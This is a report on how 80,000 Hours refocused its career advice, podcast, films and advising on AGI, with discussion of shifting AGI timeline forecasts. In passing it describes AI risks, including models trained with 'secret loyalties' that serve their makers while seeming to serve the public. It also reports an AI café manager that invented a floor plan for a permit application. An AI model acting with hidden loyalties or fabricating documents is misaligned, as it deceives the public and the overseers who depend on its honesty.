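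Maxtandy accepted that the age of the forecasts mattered somewhat. But the superforecasters had expected rapid progress and still considered extinction unlikely, he argued, so somewhat faster progress should not raise their estimate of the danger very much. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. By this reasoning, AGI could arrive by 2030 and prove fairly safe, in which case short timelines alone would not justify the new strategy.

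### How likely does AGI have to be?

80,000 Hours' decision did not depend on AGI being more likely than not by 2030. In June 2025, it told its newsletter subscribers that there was "a good chance" AGI would not arrive by then (80,000 Hours, 2025). The announcement had called the strategy a bet that might fail but was right in expectation, meaning that its benefits outweighed its downsides when each possible outcome was weighted by its probability. The organisation published no calculation, but a simple example shows how such a bet can make sense.

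All the numbers here are invented. They stand for the amount of good 80,000 Hours might do, in arbitrary units. Let p be the chance that timelines are short.

| Strategy | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (new work almost entirely on AI) | 100 | 30 |
| Broad (new work on several causes) | 40 | 50 |

The expected value of the narrow strategy is 100p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 70p. For the broad strategy it is 40p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 10p. The two are equal when 80p = 20, so p = 25%. Above that, the narrow strategy does more good on average. With a 30% chance of short timelines, its expected value is 51 and the broad strategy's is 47, even though long timelines are more than twice as likely as short ones.

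The threshold is below half because the narrow strategy gains 60 units if timelines are short and loses only 20 if they are long. If G is the gain and L is the loss, the two strategies tie when p, the probability of short timelines, equals L / (G + L). So which strategy is better depends on G and L as much as on any forecast.

| Invented assumption | G | L | Tie at p = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 20 | 25% |
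| Others would have done much of the AI work | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Narrowing badly damages reputation and reach | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Both of these | 20 | 60 | 75% |
| The stakes in the short case are 100 times higher | 6,000 | 20 | 0.3% |

Commenters on the announcement were in effect arguing about these quantities. Jakob Lohmar thought effective altruism should have at least one organisation giving career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. A user called Jason replied that one could make the same argument for an organisation focused on AI, so it was important to ask which gap someone else could fill more easily. L would be small if a newcomer could soon provide good general advice, and G would be small if one could build a good AI careers service just as quickly.

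Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to the organisation's credibility if AI levelled off at impressive but not transformative abilities. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer, and that such a plateau would probably be worse for its impact but better for the world. Siebe Rozendal pointed out that 80,000 Hours would also gain credibility if it turned out to be right.

Very high stakes lower the threshold so much that timelines hardly matter. In the last row of the table, even a 1% chance would be enough. Maxtandy was worried by this kind of reasoning and compared it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone gives in to an absurd demand because the promised payoff is enormous, however unlikely. The comparison doesn't fit Todd's estimates, which were never close to zero, but it would apply to anyone who defended the strategy using the superforecasters' 1% estimate.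 How high the stakes are depends partly on how much weight one gives to future generations.

Todd wrote that a probability below 10% would be overconfident, and treated even 10% as enough to take AGI extremely seriously. Narrowing an organisation's work requires a higher probability. With the original numbers and a 10% chance, the broad strategy scores 49 and the narrow one 37, and the narrow strategy would need to gain nine times as much as it risked to match the broad one. Todd's entire range of 30% to 80% is above the 25% threshold, but part of it falls below a threshold of 50%.

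In some cases, p doesn't affect which strategy is better. Nick Laing, another commenter, argued that 80,000 Hours might attract more people to AI work by continuing to help readers compare causes. In that case, the broad strategy could do better even if timelines were short. If AI work did more good than the alternatives even if AGI were decades away, the narrow strategy would be better whatever the forecast. The organisation had put AI first long before it expected AGI by 2030, so its staff may have thought that narrowing would do fairly little harm even if AGI came late.

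The example also leaves out mixed strategies. Once 80,000 Hours had a large collection of articles on AI, a few articles a year on other causes might do more good than the same number on AI, and a mixture would then beat both options. 80,000 Hours believed it was far from that point because it did not yet cover AI well. Its plans for 2025 still left a little room for other subjects.

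## What has happened to those timelines since?

After March 2025, many forecasters pushed their dates for AGI back by a few years, then brought them forward again. 80,000 Hours removed the date 2030 from its strategy page in early 2026, when a new generation of AI agents was already shifting opinion towards earlier dates.

### Longer forecasts in late 2025

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, caused much of the optimism around the time of the announcement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, as Wiblin (2026) recalled in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a February episode of the organisation's podcast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, described AI taking over AI research in 2027, although its writers expected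 the first superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in their story.

The limits of these models became clearer during the year. Companies had trained them mainly on mathematics and coding, and the skill mostly didn't carry over to messier work, though many people in the industry had hoped it would. A model that had become much better at mathematics still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event.

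The improvements also looked hard to repeat. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of them to letting models think for longer, and there weren't enough chips to increase thinking time another tenfold or hundredfold for ordinary use. Training was inefficient too, since a model might write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computing power a millionth as efficiently as the earlier training on text.

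Several forecasts moved later. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that full automation of AI research before 2028 would now probably take a large breakthrough, and that steady progress with known methods would rarely be enough. *AI 2027* had left out the tendency of improvements to become harder to find, and correcting this helped push its dates back by one to two years. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by the end of January 2026. Shortly before 80,000 Hours announced its decision, the median had been as early as April 2030, which was unusually early for this forecast.

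AI progress had not slowed down. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. GPT-5 was on this trend, though many people considered it a failure. The doubts were about whether companies could afford to keep up this pace and whether the progress would ever reach ordinary jobs.

### The January 2026 revision

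In December 2025, 80,000 Hours still called AGI by 2030 plausible on its strategy page. After January it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade". In a note on the change, 80,000 Hours said it still considered AGI by 2030 plausible but now put more probability on 2030 to 2035, without giving either period a majority.

The note fits quite different forecasts. An organisation could write it if it gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a 30% chance in the following five years and a 50% chance after that, or if it gave chances of 40%, 45% and 15% for the same periods, which would make AGI by 2035 very likely. The new wording is harder to prove wrong, because a reader could count the decade from the page's publication in 2025 or from the edit.

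80,000 Hours had never said that AGI by 2030 was more likely than not, so the revision doesn't contradict its original argument. It does weaken the case for raising the bar for new work on other causes, which the organisation had done because it could not yet cover AI well. A few more years would give it more time to hire writers and cover both.

### What changed in 2026

Wiblin later called the February episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". In December 2025, thousands of programmers had begun to report that they could leave substantial projects to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, who had called AI agents "slop" in October, changed his mind within two months. Wiblin reconsidered the evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded on 3 July, which 80,000 Hours (2026) posted on the Effective Altruism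 Forum on 4 August.

METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete were among the most important evidence. Most tasks in its original set had taken people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, so METR added longer ones to keep up with AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an early reading of the new results, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It treated this as a sign that AGI might be about three years away, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

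In July 2026, Wiblin said the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every four months, or growing about eightfold a year. The best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of tasks long enough to test their limits. In March 2025, when Todd compared doubling times of seven and four months, the limit was about an hour. Over the next 16 months, the slower rate would have raised it to about five hours and the faster rate to about 16. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but the result is much closer to Todd's faster case.

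These are mostly software tasks, which AI companies find easiest to train for. The people METR uses for comparison are also new to the code, and Wiblin thought that an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. METR's measure requires only a 50% success rate. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with that rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly finds a clear acceleration since 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to check.

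Some of the best evidence on messy work came from Andon Labs, which put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone are weak evidence, but the mistakes show that the models were far from doing a manager's whole job. Wiblin thought the models were improving at such work, but knew of no test that could show whether this progress was catching up with their progress in coding.

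Wiblin also withdrew part of the earlier argument about cost. Redwood Research had found that as METR's tasks grew longer, AI still completed them for about 3% of what a person would cost, so longer thinking was not making AI uneconomical, at least on those tasks. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an annualised rate of 700% over six months, which made it easier to pay for larger models. Wiblin warned that such figures are averages over very short periods.

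Altogether, the evidence shortened Wiblin's timelines by about a year. Wiblin gave specific dates for the full automation of AI research, which could come before AGI and help bring it about.

| Wiblin's view of fully automated AI research | In January 2026 | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be shocking | 2027 | 2026 |
| Imaginable | 2028 | 2027 |
| Plausible | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 |

Wiblin still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. A company that automated its research staff would still need chips to run experiments, and a shortage might limit it to doubling its speed. Success in coding might also bring little improvement in judgement and original research.

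### How far apart forecasts remained

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. Wiblin found this hard to interpret as evidence about AGI, partly because OpenAI had not said how much computing power it had spent on such problems. He decided to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and to watch its performance at messy work more closely.

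In 2025, interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel helped spread the view that AI would need a major advance, such as learning on the job as people do, before it could take on significant jobs. When capable agents arrived, Wiblin saw no progress on this problem and attributed their success to more data and computing power.

People at AI companies gave some of the earliest dates. Todd told the 80,000 Hours podcast in May that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%, and thought many people at the leading companies shared this view. Wiblin quoted Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government. Christiano had written in March, in a personal capacity, that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

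Others expected a much longer wait. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in 2025 in an episode called "AGI is still 30 years away". In July 2026, according to Wiblin, some people in the industry still thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was 15 to 25 years away.

80,000 Hours has not published its own new probability alongside these. In May 2026 it used 2040 as a deliberately conservative date on its strategy page. Wiblin's July estimate and Todd's October estimate were both personal; Todd gave a fast scenario a 40% chance. The note from early 2026 is still the clearest statement in the organisation's name, but it may be out of date because Wiblin's timelines have since shortened.

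### When should a person aim to have impact?

In the same May 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, given when his new book came out, Todd offered a way to plan without settling on a date. He described three scenarios that differ mainly in when AI can do AI research by itself.

| Scenario | What happens | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI automates AI research within a couple of years; AGI follows by about 2030, perhaps in 2028 or 2029 | Contributing now, especially for people with established careers |
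| Medium | Bottlenecks, such as slower growth in computing power, delay automated research until the early 2030s | Spending some years building skills and seniority first |
| Slow | Current methods run out and progress stalls, possibly for several decades | Exploring more options and investing in skills for longer |

Some people argue that everyone should plan for the fast scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's help would matter most. Todd pointed out that a student starting university in 2026 might not have graduated by 2029. Someone with ten years of experience in government might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so gaining experience first can be worth some risk of being too late.

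Todd suggested planning for a date somewhat later than the fast scenario, when a person's growing ability to help balances the falling value of that help. His figures allow a rough estimate of this trade-off. If someone becomes ten times as useful over ten years, their ability grows by about 26% a year on average. Another year of preparation is then worthwhile if the value of a given amount of help falls by less than about 21% that year, after accounting for the chance that AGI arrives first. If they become a hundred times as useful in that time, the limit is about 37%.

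80,000 Hours says its website mostly targets the younger end of an audience aged 18 to 45. Many of these readers would have more to offer in the early 2030s than before 2030, so the January revision made the organisation's advice on AI more useful to them, even though it weakened the case for acting immediately.

### Did 80,000 Hours say what would change its mind?

In the announcement, 80,000 Hours and Bowerman had promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong so that the organisation could react quickly. The commenter who had proposed thresholds for AI investment and model performance asked 80,000 Hours to make them public, to reassure people working on other causes that the change was reversible. Maxtandy hoped for a reversal after a year or two. Fenwick told another critic in the comments on the announcement that the organisation would assess its performance, any unexpected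 downsides, and whether events were matching its expectations.

80,000 Hours does not appear to have published any thresholds since then. In its September 2025 review, it chose to cover past work and leave out future plans. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 gives targets for some programmes but no conditions for reversing the strategy. That update was still the most recent one listed in its *Organisational reviews* in September 2026. The team's posts between then and November were about its cultural values and a legal vacancy.

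The organisation may have private criteria for changing its strategy, since it has a strategic analysis team that helps it assess its impact and make decisions. But readers can't check whether those criteria have been met, or whether the organisation changed them when the evidence changed. The January revision is the best public indication of how much it would take to change the strategy. 80,000 Hours came to think that AGI was more likely to arrive in the early 2030s than before 2030, but it kept the strategy.

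Good thresholds for AI progress would have been hard to choose. On GDPval, an OpenAI test based on tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although these later graders were AI models. A threshold based on this test would have suggested that AI was ready to replace professionals when it still struggled to run a café. A threshold based on investment would have given no reason to reverse the decision, because the large technology companies were spending perhaps $600 billion on AI in 2026.

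80,000 Hours could more easily have set thresholds for its own performance. For example, it could have promised to reconsider if few people had found useful AI jobs through its services by a certain date, or if most of those who did would have found them anyway. Whatever happened to timelines, these conditions would have tested its claim that it could help more people influence AGI.

### What kind of news would weaken the case?

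Most of the news since March 2025 has affected only estimates of when AGI will arrive. If METR's doubling time returned to seven months, or if nobody had automated AI research by 2028, AGI might arrive a few years later. 80,000 Hours would then have reason to give readers more time to train and to put less effort into filling jobs quickly. Global health or nuclear security would become a better subject for its next article only if the delay were long enough for it to cover AI well first.

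A plateau in AI progress lasting several decades would weaken the case for the decision much more. It might begin around 2030 if companies could no longer afford larger models and AI still couldn't do most jobs. Work on AI could still be valuable, but there would be no special reason to do so much of it now, and 80,000 Hours would have given up years of research on other problems.

The case for focusing on AGI could weaken even if AGI arrived on schedule. Researchers might find reliable ways to control advanced AI, or so many people might enter the field that one more would make little difference. Governments might also be able to rewrite the rules for AI easily after AGI arrived, which would make early influence less valuable.

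Very fast progress could be a particular problem for a careers service. It would make the risks more urgent, but a reader who needed three years to change careers would be too late if AGI arrived in 2028. 80,000 Hours would then do more good by finding experienced people for urgent jobs than by introducing students to the subject.

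## What changed in its articles, podcast and videos?

In the six months after the announcement, 80,000 Hours added a section on AI to its website, reordered its list of problems and started a YouTube channel about the risks from AI. Its podcast moved towards AI more slowly, as the team hired new hosts.

### The website

The AI section includes Todd's article on the case for AGI by 2030. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours also rewrote its main article on power-seeking AI to take account of recent evidence, and published profiles of three other dangers:

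- AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses advanced AI to take control of a country and perhaps keep it for good;
- catastrophic misuse, in which malicious people use AI to create new weapons;
- gradual disempowerment, in which competition leads people to hand over control to AI a little at a time, without any sudden takeover.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours put a profile on power grabs near the top of its list of problems. The profile replaced an older one on "stable totalitarianism", partly because a small group could gain dangerous power without setting up a totalitarian state. One worry was "secret loyalties", where an AI system seems to serve the public but its makers have trained it to advance their own interests. 80,000 Hours was unsure how likely or severe such power grabs would be. It thought an extra person might do even more good here than on AI takeover, because so few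 people were working on the problem. It also thought the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it. It admitted that it didn't yet have well-developed career advice on all the new subjects.

80,000 Hours also merged its separate categories into one ranking and made nuclear weapons part of the entry on great power conflict. It removed three "meta" problems, which are ways of getting better at solving other problems: building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making, and global priorities research. It said it had always struggled to rank these against the problems they were meant to help solve. The articles on them stayed online. The change was partly tidying up, but two of the three had shared the top category with AI in 2016.

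By March 2026 the list began with power-seeking AI, people using AI to seize power, and pandemics. Five "emerging" problems followed, including the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space. Six of these eight were about AI. Great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change were further down the list.

In September 2026, the site menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change. It also listed nine AI-focused career paths, followed by eight others such as journalism, earning to give and nuclear weapons security. None of the eight was specifically about animals, global health or the climate. The main menu offered the general career guide first and AI careers second. This fits Bowerman's April 2025 plan to keep sending new visitors to the guide and perhaps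 add a second route for people who already cared about AI.

The older profiles are therefore easy to find, but they will become less reliable. In the questions and answers below the ranking, 80,000 Hours says it is "no longer actively investigating" issues unrelated to the transformative effects of advanced AI, and that its views on them "aren't likely to stay current". It still offers some comparisons from its earlier research, for example that people can often do more good by working on factory farming than on global health or climate change. The warning is clear, but a reader who looks only at the ranking could assume that 80,000 Hours keeps every entry equally up to date.

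In the second half of 2025 the web team hired three writer-researchers and a content associate, which eased the staff shortage that had led to this restriction. In March 2026 the organisation evidently still thought their time was better spent on AI.

### The podcast

The podcast team planned to devote about 80% of its episodes to AI. Staff gave different figures for the earlier share in their comments on the announcement by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman. Rodriguez counted 12 AI episodes out of 38 in 2024, or 32%, while Bowerman estimated about 40% for the previous two years.

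Both can be right if AI made up a larger share of episodes in 2023 than in 2024. The review lists 31 main-feed interviews for 2023. Adding Rodriguez's 38 episodes makes 69, and 40% of 69 is about 28. If 12 of those 28 came out in 2024, the other 16 came out in 2023 and would be just over half of that year's 31 interviews. The periods don't match exactly, because Bowerman was writing in April 2025, and staff may have classified some borderline episodes differently.

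The review also gives 45 interviews for 2024, seven more than Rodriguez, who may have left out repeats or special episodes. If none of the extra seven was about AI, AI's share that year would fall to 27%.

Rodriguez counted 26 podcast episodes on subjects other than AI in 2024. At the podcast's usual rate of 30 to 45 interviews a year, the new plan would leave a fifth, or six to nine, for those subjects, between two-thirds and three-quarters fewer than in 2024. But the team was also considering releasing three episodes a week. A fifth of those would be about 31 a year, more than in 2024, so the effect on other causes depended on how much the podcast grew as well as on AI's share of episodes.

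The team seems to have kept to its plan. Judging by their titles, 16 of the 20 episodes that 80,000 Hours released between 31 March and 6 August 2026 (80%) are about AI. An earlier listing by Wiblin and Rodriguez, in *80,000 Hours Podcast*, has five episodes from late January and February. Four are about AI and the fifth is a repeat of an old interview about depression and anxiety, so the combined share is still 80%. Titles are only a rough guide. For example, the count includes Todd's interview about updated career advice because much of it concerned AI timelines.

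Between March and August the podcast released about one episode a week. At that rate it would produce about 11 episodes a year on subjects other than AI, less than half the number in 2024. Few of these non-AI episodes seem to be about competing causes. The four from the spring and summer covered global health, staying sane while trying to save the world, what makes a dream job, and war between galaxies. Rodriguez had been sad to give up episodes on invertebrate welfare, global health and wild animal suffering, and only one of the 25 episodes was clearly about any of these.

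By August, the show's description had also changed from in-depth conversations about "the world's most pressing problems" to "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else". The show had four hosts instead of two, and the team had begun to make short explainers as well as long interviews.

In *Changes to the 80k podcast*, 80,000 Hours said it hoped the show would guide people's decisions in their current roles as well as their choice of where to work. An episode could be useful without persuading anyone to change jobs, for example by helping a civil servant write a better rule on AI. De Santis, who coordinated a recruitment post for the organisation in August 2026, wrote that the team regularly heard from listeners in government and at leading AI companies who found the interviews useful for their work. These reports are encouraging, but listeners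 who got nothing from an episode are less likely to write in.

The audience was growing before the change of strategy. Listening and viewing time rose by 22% in 2024, which the organisation attributed to its video releases, and in June 2025 it was on course to reach 560,000 hours that year, about 50% more than in 2024. YouTube's share of the time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. The team had decided in late 2024 to film its interviews, so the growth is weak evidence of whether listeners liked the turn towards AI. 80,000 Hours also warned that people watching on YouTube might be less engaged than its other listeners. De Santis advertised for someone to take on projects that "currently fall between the cracks", including an evaluation of the impact of episodes.

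### The films

The video team launched its channel, AI in Context, on 9 July 2025 with a 34-minute film about the *AI 2027* scenario. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the film had nearly two million within a week and passed ten million by March 2026. The second film was about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, December 2025), by the team's head, gives figures for both films.

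| | *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 9 July 2025 | 2 October 2025 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |

Messinger thought the first film did well because *AI 2027* was already a popular subject, the film told a story, and it looked cinematic. The host, Aric Floyd, used to be an actor, and the producer, Phoebe Brooks, came from the film industry. The organisation also sent the film to about 500,000 newsletter subscribers.

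Some viewers found it alarmist or too speculative, and Matt Reardon criticised it for not making an argument. Messinger and Floyd (2026) expressed a similar view of the team's work in *New Video*, writing that they felt they had been circling around their central message and wanted to go through the whole case for worrying about loss of control over AI at least once. They did this in a third film, released in March 2026 and based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, and the film also includes a member of Congress and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. In the film, the team also explains where it disagrees with the book.

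The third film came out more than five months after the second. Messinger had written in January that an average of more than three months per film seemed bad, given the possibility of short timelines. The average gap between the first three releases was four months. Messinger and Floyd said they had avoided releasing a film during the holidays and had attempted something ambitious. Scriptwriting was the main bottleneck, so they planned to have three people work on scripts in parallel.

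### What is an hour of viewing worth?

80,000 Hours measures much of its reach in "engagement hours". These include time people spend with its website, podcast, videos, books and audio articles, but exclude advising, the job board and most time that comes from paid marketing. The total for 2024 was about 579,000 hours, and by the end of 2025 people had spent more than twice that long watching the first film alone.

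According to Messinger, the first film cost $0.11 per hour watched and the second $0.39, although the rounded totals work out to about $0.42 for the second. Vasco Grilo, commenting on a summary of the review by 80,000 Hours, divided all the organisation's costs by its engagement hours and got much higher figures of $14.90 per hour in 2022 and $18.00 in 2024. But those costs include advisers, headhunters and the job board, whose users aren't counted in the hours, so the comparison makes the films look cheaper relative to articles and podcasts than they are.

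An hour watching a film is also probably worth less than an hour reading the website. Viewers are less likely to be the people the organisation wants to reach, and watching takes less effort than reading, though few viewers would have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. Messinger considered it reasonable to value an hour of viewing at between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading.

| | If viewing is worth 1/3 as much as reading | If it is worth 1/300 as much |
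|---|---|---|
| First film, cost per equivalent hour of reading | $0.33 | $33 |
| Second film, cost per equivalent hour of reading | $1.17 | $117 |
| Value of both films, in hours of reading | About 606,000 | About 6,000 |

People spent about 157,000 hours reading the website in 2024. Messinger estimated that the two films could have been worth anywhere from about two weeks to nearly four years of reading at that rate. Messinger thought that even at the lowest value, their cost would be towards the cheaper end of what 80,000 Hours considered worthwhile.

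Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared channels by minutes of viewing per dollar, then adjusted the results for the importance of the audience, how well each channel conveyed its message, and how far they agreed with that message. As a benchmark, they calculated that paying people the average global income to watch videos would buy ten minutes per dollar. The first film achieved about 525 minutes per dollar before any adjustment, on Messinger's figures, so it was clearly a cheap way to get people's attention. The ranking of channels is less reliable. One creator, Michaël Trazzi, said that correcting the data on his videos raised his adjusted score from 18 to 389.

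None of these calculations measures whether anyone changed careers. Messinger wrote that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the films changed their behaviour. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but wasn't sure how. When a commenter from an animal charity evaluator asked what the team was evaluating for, Messinger replied in January 2026 that the team had not yet settled on a final measure and called this its biggest open question. The third film had clearer next steps and a new web page to help viewers choose among them.

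The films could be worthwhile even if they persuaded few people. Suppose, for illustration, that one view in every 100,000 led to a useful career change that would not have happened otherwise. The first two films would then have produced about 116 such changes by December 2025, at a cost of about $2,900 each. If the rate were one in a million, they would have produced about 12, at about $29,000 each. The viewing figures would be the same in both cases, so 80,000 Hours would have to follow up with viewers, or ask people entering the field what had influenced them, to tell the difference.

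### Marketing and website visits

80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships in the two and a half years to mid-2025. The results generally met its expectations, but an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. 80,000 Hours decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more effort into videos and other material that people might find or share without advertising. It kept its book giveaway, which had sent out about 32,000 books in 2024.

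80,000 Hours cut advertising spending because of the quality of the new users, not as a direct result of its focus on AI, although its marketing team had also begun testing messages for people mainly interested in AI. It is a little awkward that the organisation moved money away from advertisements because they reached the wrong people while it expanded a film programme whose audience it couldn't yet identify. This is easier to defend because, as 80,000 Hours points out in its 2026 strategy, each extra click on an advertisement costs money, whereas an extra viewer costs almost nothing.

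In its update for the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that website visits had fallen and newsletter growth had slowed. It said the main cause was that it had reduced marketing aimed at gaining newsletter subscribers.

This explanation is plausible, and reading may have fallen less than visits did. Between 2020 and 2024, visits rose by 92% but reading time rose by 45%, so the average visit shortened from about 1.9 minutes to 1.4. Many of the extra visitors evidently read very little. However, the organisation narrowed its subjects in the same year as it cut its marketing, so it is unclear from the totals how many readers left because they wanted advice on something else. Some people may also now get the organisation's advice through AI chatbots without visiting the site. 80,000 Hours counts the language models that serve its readers as part of its target audience.

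### The book

Penguin Random House published the new edition of the career guide in late May 2026, as *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. One of its two new AI chapters covers AI's effects on the job market, and the other argues that AI is the most pressing issue facing society. The online guide makes the same case in its chapter *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, which puts loss of control over AI and the use of AI to concentrate power among the highest-ranking problems.

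The guide has attracted readers before. In the month after 80,000 Hours released the guide's second edition online in 2023, about three times as many people subscribed to its newsletter as in the month before. Over six months, the time people spent on the site each week rose by about 30%. These figures also measure interest, and a subscriber may never consider changing jobs.

### Advice for people who can't change jobs

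On 25 November 2026, the organisation's Substack newsletter published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), an article for people who were worried about AI but couldn't work on it full time. Wiblin suggested seven projects and asked readers to pick one and start that week. The projects included talking frankly to friends and colleagues, posting about AI on social media, and writing to, calling or visiting elected representatives.

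Wiblin argued that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but few people treated it as a top political priority. If they did, he said, the US government could easily stop a race towards superintelligence, because such a race depends on a few thousand experts and on chips from a few factories. Slowing China as well might require a treaty, concessions or threats.

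This is quite different from career advice. The aim is to get a few hours of political effort from as many people as possible, while most of the organisation's work tries to help a much smaller number choose their careers. It could still affect careers indirectly, since Wiblin hoped that people who spoke up might lead someone else to take a full-time job in the field.

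## What changed in its advising, job board and headhunting?

80,000 Hours' advisers, headhunters and job board staff now form a single career services team, which had 12 of the organisation's 50 staff in early 2026. They deal with far fewer people than the films reach, but work much closer to the moment when someone takes a job. Since the announcement, the team has increasingly focused on people who could soon do useful work on AI. In July 2026 it stopped listing jobs for experienced people in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

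### Who gets a call with an adviser?

Calls take a lot of staff time, so the advisers have always turned many people away. *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)* (Todd, 2020) estimated three to four hours per person. At that time, the team spoke to about a fifth of applicants, choosing almost entirely people with at least a 5% chance of succeeding in one of its priority career paths or a similar path. For a while it became more open. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022), it spoke to about half of applicants in 2021, and it encouraged anyone unsure to apply.

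| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14 |
| Average usefulness rating (1 to 7) | 5.91 | 5.98 | 5.88 | 5.91 | 6.03 |

The calls per 100 applications don't match the shares given at the time, probably because some people apply or talk to an adviser more than once, and because the organisation has since changed how it tracks its figures. Even so, applications grew tenfold in four years while calls grew less than fivefold, so most applicants were already not getting a call before the organisation turned to AGI.

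By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had raised its bar for advising applicants, partly because it had too few advisers. It said this had reduced the number of calls by about 20%, but it is unclear exactly when the drop happened. Calls fell by 13% between 2023 and 2024, and the organisation expected around 1,400 in 2025, a small rise on 2024. Its four advisers planned about 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of 1,200, or 20% below the 2023 level. In May 2026 it advertised for up to three more advisers. 80,000 Hours said that not growing faster in earlier years had probably been a mistake, in reply to a comment on the recruitment post that Koehler coordinated that month.

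80,000 Hours raised the bar further for applicants who were not mainly interested in AI, as Bowerman had planned in April 2025. The published figures don't separate applicants by cause, so outsiders can't tell how much harder it became for this group to get a call. A year later, *Open position*, 80,000 Hours' job description for advisers, said the calls were largely about AI safety, with a smaller proportion about biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas.

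The team also began approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, without waiting for them to apply. This fits how 80,000 Hours says it chooses which individual users to help, based on how much good it expects that help to do. Short timelines favour people who already have experience.

The invitation to apply changed in the same direction in autumn 2026. In September, 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* offered to help people evaluate causes and career options. By late November, *Talk through what's happening in AI* offered an overview of the field of AI risk, including which jobs were hard to fill, and gave priority to people who could "make a big difference soon", which often means those with at least five years of work experience. In 2020, by contrast, most of the organisation's effort went to people aged 20 to 35. Students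 and people who don't know which problem to work on can still apply. The team still has some knowledge of other causes, as one of the five advisers, Jack Rafferty, founded a global health charity that works to prevent lead poisoning.

Software now makes some of the decisions about who gets an advising call. 80,000 Hours developed the software's criteria from more than 6,000 calls and more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand. When it is highly confident that the software's decision matches what its staff would decide, it may act on that decision without anyone reading the application. It checks these decisions periodically, and applicants can ask for another review. This saves advisers time, but criteria based on past decisions need adjusting whenever the organisation changes whom it most wants to help.

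### The AI adviser

People who don't get a call, or don't want to apply for one, can use a chatbot. 80,000 Hours launched a test version, AdvisorBot, in late 2025 to help people prepare for calls, explore jobs and get career advice. By September 2026 anyone could use it without applying. Users can upload a CV and ask for suggestions from the job board. 80,000 Hours calls the chatbot experimental and warns that its answers don't necessarily represent the organisation's views.

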